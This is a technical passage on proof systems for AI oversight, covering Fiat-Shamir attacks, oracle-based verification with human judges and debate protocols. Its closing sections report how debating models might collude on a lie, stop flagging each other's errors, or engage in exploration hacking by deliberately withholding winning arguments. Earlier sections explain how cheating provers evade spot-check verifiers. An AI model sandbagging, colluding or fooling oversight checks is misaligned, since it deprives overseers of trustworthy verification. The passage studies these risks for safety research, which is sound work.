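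Choosing the hash function at random removes the problem. If the verifier draws a random key that selects one of 2¹²⁸ functions, a short program cannot contain a separate collision for each, so it has to search for one. But the cryptographer Matthew Green admits in a blog post, *A footnote on collision-resistance*, that the keys cryptographers add in their papers have nothing to do with how people use hash functions. Any fixed function that has a bad input, including a neural network with frozen weights, has the same problem.

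Rogaway instead states the reduction itself as the theorem. The conventional theorem is that if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient collision finder exists. For a fixed function, that conclusion is worthless because the collision finder exists whether or not the attack does. Rogaway's version gives explicit instructions for turning an attack into a collision, so people who can break the protocol can also produce a collision, which nobody has done so far. The instructions need not involve reading the attacker's code. They can use anything that carries out the attack, such as a sealed device, a huge program or a human brain.

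This kind of assurance depends on the date. Rogaway's example was SHA-1, a 160-bit hash function with no known collision in 2007. In 2017, researchers at CWI in Amsterdam and at Google published a collision, two different files with the same hash. Finding it took about 2⁶³ hash computations, compared with 2⁸⁰ for the general attack. Anyone can now copy those files, so limiting a cheater's computing power doesn't stop them from using the collision.

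### Taking the verifier out of the conversation

Interaction is inconvenient because the verifier has to be online and the transcript convinces nobody else. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to remove it from protocols in which the verifier sends only random choices. The prover hashes the statement and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result in place of the verifier's next message. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof. Silvio Micali applied this method to Kilian's protocol to get a proof that consists of a single message.

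The step lets a cheater make many attempts, even when the hash function is perfect. Suppose r in Freivalds's check is a hash of the tables A, B and C. A wrong table passes with probability at most one in a million, and a dishonest provider can design its errors to reach that figure. In the interactive version, the provider gets one attempt and the business notices a failure. With the hash, the provider can try many wrong tables on its own machine and send only one that passes. It has an even chance of finding one after about 700,000 tries, which take a modern computer little time. Designers therefore need a much smaller error probability, such as 2⁻¹²⁸. They also lose the protection that Brassard and Crépeau described, because the cheater no longer has to finish while a verifier is waiting.

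A protocol that was sound against every prover becomes an argument at best, since a prover with unlimited computing power can find a hash value that lets it cheat. To show that efficient cheaters fail, cryptographers usually rely on the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a completely random function that all parties can query but nobody can describe. In this model a cheater can only keep trying, and its chance of success is roughly the number of tries times the soundness error of the interactive protocol.

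In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) exploited the fact that real hash functions, unlike random oracles, have a description. Suppose a system reveals its secret key to anyone who submits a string x that is the code of a hash function, provided that running the code on x gives the same output as the system's own hash of x. If the system's hash is truly random, the two values agree only by luck. If the system uses any actual hash function, an attacker can submit that function's code and get the key. Canetti and colleagues used this idea to build signature and encryption schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function in its place. They called the schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that published systems had the same defect. For many years cryptographers could reasonably reply that nobody would build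 such a scheme.

That reply became weaker in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard protocol based on GKR. In this protocol, the prover claims to know a secret input for which a given circuit outputs only zeros. It commits to the input and then runs GKR, using hashes for the random draws.

A simple version of the attack uses a circuit with two outputs. GKR encodes them as a polynomial W(x) whose values at 0 and 1 are the two outputs. The verifier tests the claim that both are zero by checking that W(r) = 0 at a random r, which is computed by hashing the commitment to the input. The attackers' circuit computes the commitment to its own input and hashes it to get the same r. It then outputs −r and 1 − r. These are never both zero, so the claim is always false. But they make W(x) equal to x − r, so W(r) = 0 is true. Every value the prover has to defend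 from there on is also true, so it can follow the protocol honestly.

This would work only by luck against a verifier that draws r itself after the commitment. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can put the new function into the circuit. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same results but the attacker can get a proof accepted for any output they choose. A customer who knows what a program computes would therefore also have to examine how it is written.

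Cryptographers disagreed about how much this matters. Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), took it as a warning that idealised models can inspire confidence in schemes that are completely insecure. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the result exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. The attacker must choose the circuit, and the circuit must be deep enough to compute the hash, so there is little danger to a service that proves the results of one carefully inspected program. Services that accept programs from strangers are more exposed, though they can refuse circuits deep enough to contain their own hash function. A verifier that can stay online can defend itself more simply by drawing its own random numbers after each of the prover's messages.

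## What can be proved when correctness rests on human judgement

Suppose an AI model drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses, and a company wants to know whether its lawyer would approve every one. Nobody can write the lawyer's judgement as a program, so we model it as an oracle, a function O that takes a clause and returns 1 for "acceptable" or 0 for "not acceptable". This idealises the lawyer, since the oracle always gives the same answer for the same clause and its answers are correct by definition. Even so, most methods for checking a computation stop working.

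### Why sum-check fails

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point of a finite field. If the computation consults the lawyer, the verifier needs the value of O at points such as (17, 58), but no clause has that label.

GKR's way of encoding gates can define a value there. Suppose there are only four clauses, with labels (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In the field of 101 elements, the encoding's value at (17, 58) is

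$$3\,O(0,0)+82\,O(0,1)+41\,O(1,0)+77\,O(1,1).$$

Every answer has a nonzero weight, so a verifier missing even one answer cannot compute the sum. With 2²⁰ clauses, it would need more than a million answers, which is the work it was meant to avoid. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier would have nothing to check it against.

A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. In 1994, Richard Chang and colleagues proved that the equality fails for a random oracle with probability one.

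Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed debate in 2018, concluded from this, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule applies only where something like a human does the verifying, so self-proving models, whose verifier is a fixed program, can use other techniques. Irving allows that somebody may find a useful application that breaks the rule, and would welcome one because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. He also doesn't think relativising is enough, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI model's intuition.

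### One answer can decide the result

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. For any time bound t, the paper describes a computation that takes about t steps and queries a random oracle, and shows that no verifier can check it reliably if the verifier's number of queries is a vanishing fraction of t. This holds even when proofs can be any length, the protocol can have any number of rounds, and soundness is required only against efficient provers.

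The computation relies on parity. In its simplest form, it makes t queries and outputs whether the number of 1s among the answers is odd, so flipping any single answer flips the output.

Suppose that an honest prover can convince the verifier of the correct parity. Now pick one of the t questions at random and reverse the oracle's answer to it, which makes the same claim false. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and, whenever the program asks the altered question, feed it the old answer. The program then sends exactly the messages it would have sent before the change. A verifier that asks v questions hits the altered one with probability at most v/t. Otherwise everything it sees is the same as before, and it accepts. If the verifier always accepts true claims, it therefore accepts this false one with probability at least

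$$1-\frac{v}{t}.$$

With a million judgements and 10,000 questions, that is 99%. The altered oracle is just as random as the original, so the attack works against typical oracles.

The cheater does little more work than an honest prover, so restricting cheaters to polynomial time doesn't help. Cryptographic commitments don't help either, because a prover can commit to a list of answers with one wrong entry, and everything it then proves about that list is true. The contract has the same weakness if the lawyer would approve 999 clauses and reject one.

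Barbara and colleagues also considered claims that a hidden solution exists, such as a string for which the oracle gives a certain pattern of answers. To prove such a claim, the prover must send a number of bits roughly proportional to t, even if the verifier can ask many more than t questions.

A random oracle's answers are independent of each other, but a lawyer who rejects one liability clause will probably reject a similar one. The theorem rules out a protocol that works for every judge, but a protocol can still succeed by assuming something about the judge or the computation, or by adding a second prover that competes with the first.

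### Robust computations and spot checks

Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To get a false result accepted, a prover must then lie about more than that fraction of the answers, and random checks can catch the lies.

If 5% of the answers are wrong, 90 random checks find no wrong answers with probability 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, whether there are a thousand answers or a billion. But if only one answer in a million is wrong, 90 checks find none 99.99% of the time.

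| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance that 90 checks find none | Checks needed to reduce that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 90 |
| 1% | 40% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | about 4.6 million |

The computationally sound protocol uses a hash tree, as Kilian's does, to fix the answers before the prover learns which ones the verifier will check:

1. The verifier sends a randomly chosen hash function.
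2. The prover runs the computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
3. The two run Kilian's protocol. It shows that the prover has a list that matches the root, and that the computation asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts each of those questions to the oracle itself.

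Kilian's protocol checks everything except whether the answers are true, and the spot checks test that. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the probability that every spot check misses them is at most 1/e², or about 14%. More checks reduce this probability. If a fraction ε or less are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is right.

### The cost of covering every prover

A hash tree does not bind a prover with unlimited computing power, so for statistical soundness Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity instead. The verifier reads only a few positions of a long string, here the list of questions and answers, and need only reject strings that differ in many places from every valid one.

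These proofs normally assume that the string is written down somewhere the verifier can read it. Here the verifier has to ask the prover for the entries, and the prover can cheat by replacing a question. For example, it might return a true verdict on an easier clause when the verifier asks for the lawyer's verdict on clause 412. If all the questions depend only on the input, the prover can use the GKR protocol to prove that each one is the right question.

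Often, though, a question depends on earlier answers. The protocol then sorts the questions into levels, so that each depends only on answers from lower levels, and runs a proximity proof for every level. Before these proofs begin, the prover sends a checksum of each level, built from an error-correcting code. Two different lists that are both close to the same list can't share a checksum, so the prover can't switch between them later. This follows from algebra, so it holds however much computing power the prover has. But the checksum must distinguish all the lists with up to the permitted number of wrong answers, so its length grows with that number.

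The table compares the resources needed for a computation with input length n, depth D, and ℓ questions in d levels. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of each question.

| | Sound against every prover | Sound against efficient provers |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness error | 2⁻σ, for any chosen σ | at most 1/2 per run |
| Questions to the oracle | σd/ε | 1/ε |
| Rounds | dD | constant |
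| Verifier's computing time | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | 1/ε + n, times a power of the security parameter |
| Assumption | none | collision-resistant hashing |

For a computation with a single level and a fixed soundness error, the number of questions to the oracle is similar in both columns. The main difference is the term εℓD. With a million questions, depth 100 and 5% robustness, this term is five million, while 1/ε is 20. If the oracle is a lawyer, five million steps of machine time cost almost nothing compared with 20 more questions. Cryptography therefore saves the verifier computing time and rounds of conversation, but it saves little of the lawyer's time.

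The verifier can also reduce one term by increasing the other. A computation that tolerates 5% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier can run the protocol with the smaller figure, which makes both terms 10,000. This would make sense for a cheap oracle such as a database, but not for a lawyer.

### Would human judgements be robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

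Redundancy of this kind protects against stray errors, but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose the contract fails if any of its 1,000 clauses is bad. With one lawyer per clause, a single false answer in 1,000, or 0.1%, can hide a bad clause. If 21 lawyers vote on every clause, there are 21,000 answers, and only 11 false ones, or about 0.05%, may be enough to hide it. The computation is therefore slightly less robust, even though the panel is more reliable than one lawyer.

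A rule that accepts a contract when at least 90% of its clauses are acceptable does better, but still has borderline cases. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) defines robustness for one input at a time and considers only false acceptance. Under this definition, a 1,000-clause contract with 600 acceptable clauses is 30% robust, because a cheating prover must pass off 300 unacceptable clauses as acceptable. A contract with 899 acceptable clauses is only 0.1% robust, and 90 spot checks offer almost no protection against a prover that lies about the one clause it needs. The verifier doesn't need to determine whether the input is robust, but the soundness guarantee applies only if it is.

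Early answers can also have too much influence. If the first question is whether English law governs the contract, every later question may depend on the answer. Changing that answer counts as one error, even though it changes all the questions that follow.

A separate problem is that an honest prover can make mistakes. In the theorems it can query the oracle freely, but if it had to ask the lawyer all 1,000 questions, the protocol would save the lawyer no time. A real prover would be a model that predicts the lawyer's answers, sometimes wrongly. If 1% of its predictions are wrong, a verifier that makes 90 checks and rejects on any error would reject the honest prover about 60% of the time. If the verifier instead made 500 checks and tolerated up to 13 disagreements, the chance of rejecting a prover with 1% errors and the chance of accepting one with 5% errors would each be below 1%. Allowing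 for honest mistakes therefore takes more than five times as many human judgements.

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They also point out that their verifier has a complete description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. For the contract, somebody would have to write down which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Nobody has such a procedure for judging whether a research plan is sound, for example, and Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem.

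### Oracles with algebraic structure

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs only one query, and the computation need not be robust. Changing a single value of such a polynomial changes it almost everywhere. Barbara and colleagues observe that their impossibility proof therefore does not seem to extend to low-degree oracles, because it needs two nearly identical oracles.

In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the prover encodes its S questions as a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. It encodes the answers as a polynomial F, where F(z) should equal O(G(z)) at every point z of the field. The prover commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, has the prover open G(u) and F(u), and checks with the oracle whether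 O(G(u)) equals F(u).

If even one answer is wrong, F and O(G) are different polynomials, and they agree on at most S·k points when O has degree k. With S = 10⁶ questions, k = 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance that u is one of those points is at most about 3 in 10³¹. The protocol is only computationally sound, because the commitments bind only efficient provers.

The verifier asks only for the value G(u), which is almost never the label of an actual clause, so a lawyer has no basis for judging it. A database operator could supply the value, since any database extends to a low-degree polynomial. But the operator would have to hold all the data and compute a weighted sum like the one above, and the verifier would have to trust the result.

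A company could also replace the lawyer with a neural network trained to predict the lawyer's answers. If the network's weights are public, running it is an ordinary computation, and sum-check works again. But the proof establishes only what the network would answer, and the prover can search for clauses on which the network and the lawyer disagree.

### Signed judgements

A signed oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, covering both the question and the answer. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short proof that it has valid signatures for all of them and that the computation accepts. The verifier asks the oracle no questions. The computation need not be robust, because even one false answer would require a forged signature.

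These proofs are sound only against efficient provers, because a valid signature on a false answer exists and a prover with unlimited computing power could find it. The existence of such a signature does not contradict the assumption that signatures are hard to forge, so Goldwasser and Kalai show how to extract the forged signature from any prover that cheats successfully.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) applies the method to confidential data. In one example, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. A physician answers the medical questions and signs the answers. The employer can then check the conclusion without seeing the records. The paper also proves that without signatures some computations have no such private proof, even if the verifier is allowed to run longer than the computation.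 This is because a verifier cannot ask the physician about a record without knowing what the record says.

The signer must give only genuine answers and keep the key secret. Even then, a signature shows who made a judgement but not whether it is correct, since a physician who has been misled will also sign wrong answers.

The theory also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but people don't. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a certain bad clause 5% of the time, independently on each occasion. A prover that can resubmit the clause 90 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one signed approval, and it doesn't have to disclose the refusals. To guard against this, the reviewer would have to keep a record of past questions, or someone would have to limit how often the prover can ask.

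Signing also doesn't reduce the judges' work. Every answer in the computation needs a signature, so someone must judge all 1,000 clauses. Signing saves work for anyone who checks the result afterwards, which is useful if many people want to check it or if the judges are no longer available.

### Proofs that anyone can check

With spot checks, an auditor and a regulator checking the same result must each question the prover, unless it can write one proof for both. Goldwasser and Kalai show that, without signatures, robustness does not guarantee that a single proof will work. Suppose the verifier is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices when it reads the proof, and asks only a vanishing fraction of the computation's questions. If the scheme's public parameters are also much shorter than the input, such a scheme fails on some robust computation.

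Their example is a majority vote. Suppose 1,001 reviewers vote on a document and the verifier consults 64 of them. In the first oracle, everyone votes yes, and an honest prover writes a proof that the majority approves. Since the verifier is deterministic, anyone can work out which 64 reviewers it will consult. A second oracle keeps those 64 votes and changes the other 937 to no. Given the same proof, the verifier sees the same answers and accepts, although the majority is now against. The computation is robust here, since a cheater would have to misreport 437 votes, or 44% of the total, to produce a false majority.

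This outline leaves out the order of events. The votes must be fixed before the setup procedure draws the public parameters, and the parameters may affect whom the verifier consults. The proof therefore assigns a different document to every possible parameter string, which is possible because the parameters are shorter than the description of a document. For each document, it fixes the votes to suit the matching parameters. After the setup, the cheater picks the document assigned to the parameters that were drawn.

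The verifier might also look at votes on other documents, and changed votes there could expose the cheater. The proof therefore changes the votes on only a random selection of one document in 128. The cheater succeeds if its own document is in the selection and the other documents the verifier looks at are not, which happens with probability at least 1/256.

An attack that succeeds with probability 1/256 breaks a cryptographic scheme, because that probability is far from negligible, but someone who would accept a 1% error rate could tolerate it. The proof also tailors the votes to the scheme under attack, and real reviewers have no reason to vote yes exactly where a particular verifier will look. The theorem shows that no scheme of this kind is secure for every oracle, but it doesn't give a prover a way to fool ordinary reviewers.

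The theorem does not apply to a verifier that makes fresh random choices. For example, the prover could publish all 1,001 votes and every reader could check 90 of them at random, though the proof would then be as long as the list of votes.

Goldwasser and Kalai keep the proof short by giving the verifier a secret key. The setup procedure picks random positions in the list of answers and hides them in the public parameters. The prover uses the parameters to write its proof without learning the positions. With the key, the verifier can recover the answers at those positions and ask the oracle the same questions. The prover can also update the proof as the computation continues, which would suit an AI system that works on a task over many conversations.

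The number of questions is about λ/ε, where λ is the security parameter and ε is the robustness. With λ = 128 and ε = 5%, this is 2,560, so the scheme saves human effort only for computations with many more judgements than that. The scheme is sound against efficient provers, under a standard assumption about lattice problems.

An auditor can't publish the key, because anyone who learns it can answer truthfully at the hidden positions and lie everywhere else. The definition of soundness also assumes that the cheater doesn't learn which earlier proofs the verifier accepted. A prover with this information could take a true claim with a comfortable majority and submit proofs that each misreport a different vote. The verifier would reject only those with the false vote at a hidden position. After 1,001 attempts, the prover would know every position that the verifier checks.

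## Debate between an efficient honest party and an unbounded liar

A lone prover can hide one false answer among a million because the verifier doesn't know where to look. A second prover, rewarded when the first loses, can point to the false answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models on such a contest. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

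For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes are below a million. Alice claims 78,499, but the true count is 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, and since her two numbers must add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers during these rounds and then test whether that last number is prime.

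### Why two provers reach PSPACE

Shamir's proof turned statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z …" into polynomials. A debate can instead treat such a statement as a game. Alice chooses the values for "there is", Bob chooses the values for "for every", and the judge puts their choices into the formula. Alice wins if the result is true. If both play perfectly, she wins exactly when the original statement is true. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to a statement of this form, so debates can decide all of them. They can decide no others, because the tree search that keeps IP within PSPACE also finds the best play in a debate. This result is written DEBATE = PSPACE.

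This argument relativises, so no step changes if the formula can include questions to an oracle, such as a lawyer. The judge asks only about actual clauses and never needs the lawyer's answer at a non-Boolean point such as (17, 58).

However, perfect play may need enormous computing power. To count the primes up to 2ⁿ, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is too many to carry out when n = 1,000. If Bob can't count the primes, he can't tell which half of Alice's claim is wrong. So although it is cautious to assume that a liar has unlimited computing power, making the same assumption about the honest side is optimistic.

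### A limit on the honest side only

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the optimistic assumption and kept the cautious one. Their definition has a debater A, who argues that a statement x is true, a debater B, who argues that it is false, and a verifier V. All three can query an oracle O, which stands for human judgement. The honest strategies A and B run in time P_time, while V runs in time V_time and asks the oracle q questions. Write L for the set of true statements. The protocol has completeness c and soundness s, with c above 1/2 and s below it, if

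$$x\in L:\quad \Pr\big[V^{O}\text{ accepts after the debate }(A,B')\big]\ge c\quad\text{for every }B',$$

$$x\notin L:\quad \Pr\big[V^{O}\text{ accepts after the debate }(A',B)\big]\le s\quad\text{for every }A'.$$

The primes mark strategies with no limit on computing time, so the honest debater must win in polynomial time even against an opponent with no time limit. Chen and colleagues and the debate paper's introduction describe both debaters as polynomial-time, but the definition does not limit the liar this way.

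The second line gives statistical soundness against every cheating A′, but only in debates where the opponent is the honest B. If both debaters depart from their honest strategies, the definition gives no guarantee.

### Halving the computation

Suppose a computation M takes T steps and S units of memory, and A claims that it ends in "yes". In the first protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, A sends a snapshot of what the memory should contain halfway through. B says which half contains the error, and A and B repeat the process on that half. After about log₂ T rounds, the snapshots on either side of the disputed part are one step apart, and V checks that step with at most one question to the oracle.

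If the final answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, whichever snapshot A sends. An honest B finds a half with an error by running M from the start of each half. The part in dispute halves each round, so B's reruns add up to a fixed multiple of T steps, and a computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds.

In the naive protocol for circuits, the verifier chose the branch at random and could miss the false one. In a debate, the opponent knows which branch is false and chooses it, so the protocol doesn't need GKR's polynomials. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best single-prover protocol for computations with limited memory S needs verifier time that grows with S², and it can't handle an oracle.

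### Cross-examination

V still has to read 20 snapshots of the whole memory. The second protocol avoids this. A writes out a full transcript of the computation, including a predicted answer to every question for the human judge. B names one step that it claims is wrong and the earlier entries that step depends on. V reads only those entries and checks the step. A wins if the step is correct, and otherwise B wins.

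This also resolves the parity example, in which a single altered answer reversed the result. An honest B has also computed all the answers, so B can point to the altered one, and V needs to ask only one question. The impossibility theorem behind the parity example applies only to protocols with one prover.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this setting debate with cross-examination. The debaters and V can question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate. With language models, deleting the earlier messages from the context is enough to create such a copy. A copy that doesn't know what the other copies have said can't adjust its story to fit, so the debater has in effect committed to one version of events. Kilian's protocol uses a hash tree for a similar purpose, but cross-examination needs no cryptography. With computationally unbounded debaters, cross-examination extends the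 problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

An honest debater can win more often when the liar must commit to a claim in advance. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs debated which digit an image showed by taking turns revealing its pixels, four in total, to a trained classifier. The honest program won 59.7% of games when the liar could change its claimed digit during the game, and 85.2% when the liar had to name its digit at the start.

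### How much of the transcript the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits of the input and transcript that a verifier has to inspect. This number matters because human time is scarce. If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the three values Alice gave for that gate and its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

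If a debate ends with a long calculation by the verifier, Alice can also write out that calculation and let Bob dispute one gate of it. The verifier can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. The converse also holds if the verifier is given a helper string that depends only on n, a variant called PSPACE/poly. The number of bits can't be much lower. Across all possible runs, a verifier that reads q bits can look at fewer than 2^q different positions, so if the answer depends on all n input bits, it must read at least about log₂ n bits. Letting the verifier make random choices saves at most about three bits.

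The paper estimates that an input of a million bits needs around 20 queries, however hard the problem. That figure is close to the lower bound and leaves out a term. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that judges the debate, and is 43 bits with n² gates and 63 with n³. These numbers are still tiny, but they count bits rather than human judgements. Most of the 23 bits above are the address of a gate, which a person could read at a glance, while a lawyer may need an hour to answer one question about a contract clause. These results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists efficient debaters and human judgement among its open problems.

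### A judge who doesn't always give the same answer

Real judges are inconsistent and disagree with each other, so the third protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues models the judge as an oracle that answers each question "yes" with some probability, independently each time. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the remaining studies statistically. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so each study requires a question to the oracle.

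At every step of the plan, the debaters do the following:

1. A states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. For a question of judgement, this is the share of raters who would say "yes".
2. A and B each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most A's stated probability, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
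4. B may stop the debate and dispute the probability. V then puts the question to the judge many times. A wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to A's figure, and B wins if it isn't.

If B never objects, the last bit of the computation decides the outcome. Suppose A says three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If the random number is 0.40, the computation treats the study as flawed and leaves it out. If B thinks only half would, B objects, and the question goes to real people.

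The shared random number solves a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. In a computation with chance events, a liar could choose the outcomes so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely. The sum of the debaters' numbers is uniformly random as long as either debater picks honestly, so a liar can't control it.

A liar can still shade each probability by less than B can detect, and over thousands of steps the small changes may add up. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the computation M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that for any other oracle O′,

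$$\big|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| \;<\; K\,\max_{z}\big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big| .$$

If each of the judge's probabilities changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. K is about 1 when the result depends on a single judgement. It is about 100 for a rule that rejects the whole analysis if the judge finds a flaw in any of 100 studies. When none of the studies is flawed, raising the judge's probability of finding a flaw in each one from zero to a small δ raises the chance of rejection to nearly 100δ.

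The following table lists the resources that each of the three protocols uses, where l is the length of a question to the judge. It omits constant factors in the running times and in the last row.

| | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to the judge | Completeness and soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | at most 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | at most 1 | 1 and 0 |
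| Noisy judge | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | 3/5 and 2/5 |

All three protocols also work when the researcher has no plan and asks only whether caffeine helps. A then writes a plan with a justification, and the debate is about a computation that checks every part of the justification and then carries out the plan.

### Twenty million opinions about one study

K² does not depend on the length of the computation, so for a fixed K the number of human judgements is constant. The published protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has V sample the judge 192d² ln 100 times when B objects. For K = 1 this is

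$$192\times 150^2\times \ln 100 \;\approx\; 19.9\ \text{million}.$$

With K = 1, the verifier would need about 20 million independent opinions on whether one caffeine study has a clear flaw. With K = 100, it would need 200 billion. Carrying out the plan directly takes at most T judgements, so even with K = 1 the protocol saves human effort only if the plan calls for more than 20 million judgements. The honest debaters predict even more answers, since for a plan of 1,000 steps each debater samples its own prediction of the judge about 50 million times per step.

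Part of this comes from loose bounds. The proof requires V to estimate the judge's probability to within 1/1,200 with 98% confidence, and by the usual formula for opinion polls, about two million answers are enough. The rest comes from requiring such high precision, which could be relaxed. With d = 20K, the same proof gives completeness of 59% and soundness of 44%, and the formula gives about 350,000 answers. But the gap between completeness and soundness is then smaller, so V has to repeat the debate more times to become confident. Even with the published values, it takes about 130 debates and a majority vote to bring both kinds of error down to 1%.

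The theorem for the noisy judge also has a machine-checked proof in Lean. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a baby step. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* explains that the Lean version proves the protocol correct and counts only oracle queries as running time. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and the paper recommends trusting the Lean constants when in doubt. The machine-checked proof therefore does not establish the figure of 20 million, which comes from the printed protocol.

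A trained model of the judge could feasibly answer a question 20 million times. But it would have the same weakness as a network that stands in for the lawyer, because a liar could look for a study on which the model and the raters disagree.

### The opponent has to object

In the cross-examination protocol, V accepts a false claim whenever B fails to find the false step. If a million-step transcript has one false step and B rechecks only 10,000 steps at random, B finds it 1% of the time. The liar then succeeds 99% of the time, as it did in the parity example without an opponent.

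Chen and colleagues object to debate mainly because of this dependence. They point out that debate needs two models with equal abilities, the right incentives to debate, and one side that tells the truth, and they find the last assumption particularly worrying. Their own protocols use one prover but require a robust computation or an oracle with algebraic structure.

The objection that the debaters need equal abilities is weaker against doubly-efficient debate than against the 2018 version. B needs enough computing power to redo the computation and must know how people would judge each step, but it doesn't have to match a liar that has more. The reply to the objection about truthfulness is that B doesn't have to be truthful by nature, because the zero-sum game rewards it for exposing A. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize this by setting A's reward to the probability that V accepts and B's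 to the probability that V rejects. If the statement is true, A has an efficient strategy that gets at least c against every opponent. If it is false, B has an efficient strategy that gets at least 1 − s. With a noisy judge, the honest side can therefore always secure 60% of the reward.

This shows that a good strategy exists, but training still has to find it and keep it. Irving and colleagues described how training might lose it. Both models learn to be honest, and because they stop lying, both forget how to point out lies. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Practice against older versions of the opponent may prevent such cycles, but nobody can guarantee that it will. Rewarding both models when both seem honest would be worse, because they could agree on a lie.

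A model might also hold back on purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train a research assistant. One requirement is evidence that neither debater avoids arguments that would win so that training won't reinforce them, a behaviour known as exploration hacking. One of their suggested tests is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that Alice wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this kind, and that a strong safety argument along these lines is not currently possible. They also expect training to get close to the best strategies but not reach them, so they limit their case to uses where a small share of wrong answers does little harm.

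This matters more once the models are in use, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage people trusting A's answer unless B objects, with no human judge involved. Two honest models would seldom object to each other, but two models that had stopped looking for flaws would not object either, so a lack of objections would not distinguish the two cases.

The zero-sum reply is a good answer to the objection that debate assumes an honest party, but it replaces a mathematical condition with a claim about training. Statistical soundness in a single-prover protocol doesn't need such a claim, because the verifier does all the checking itself.

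### Predicting the judge

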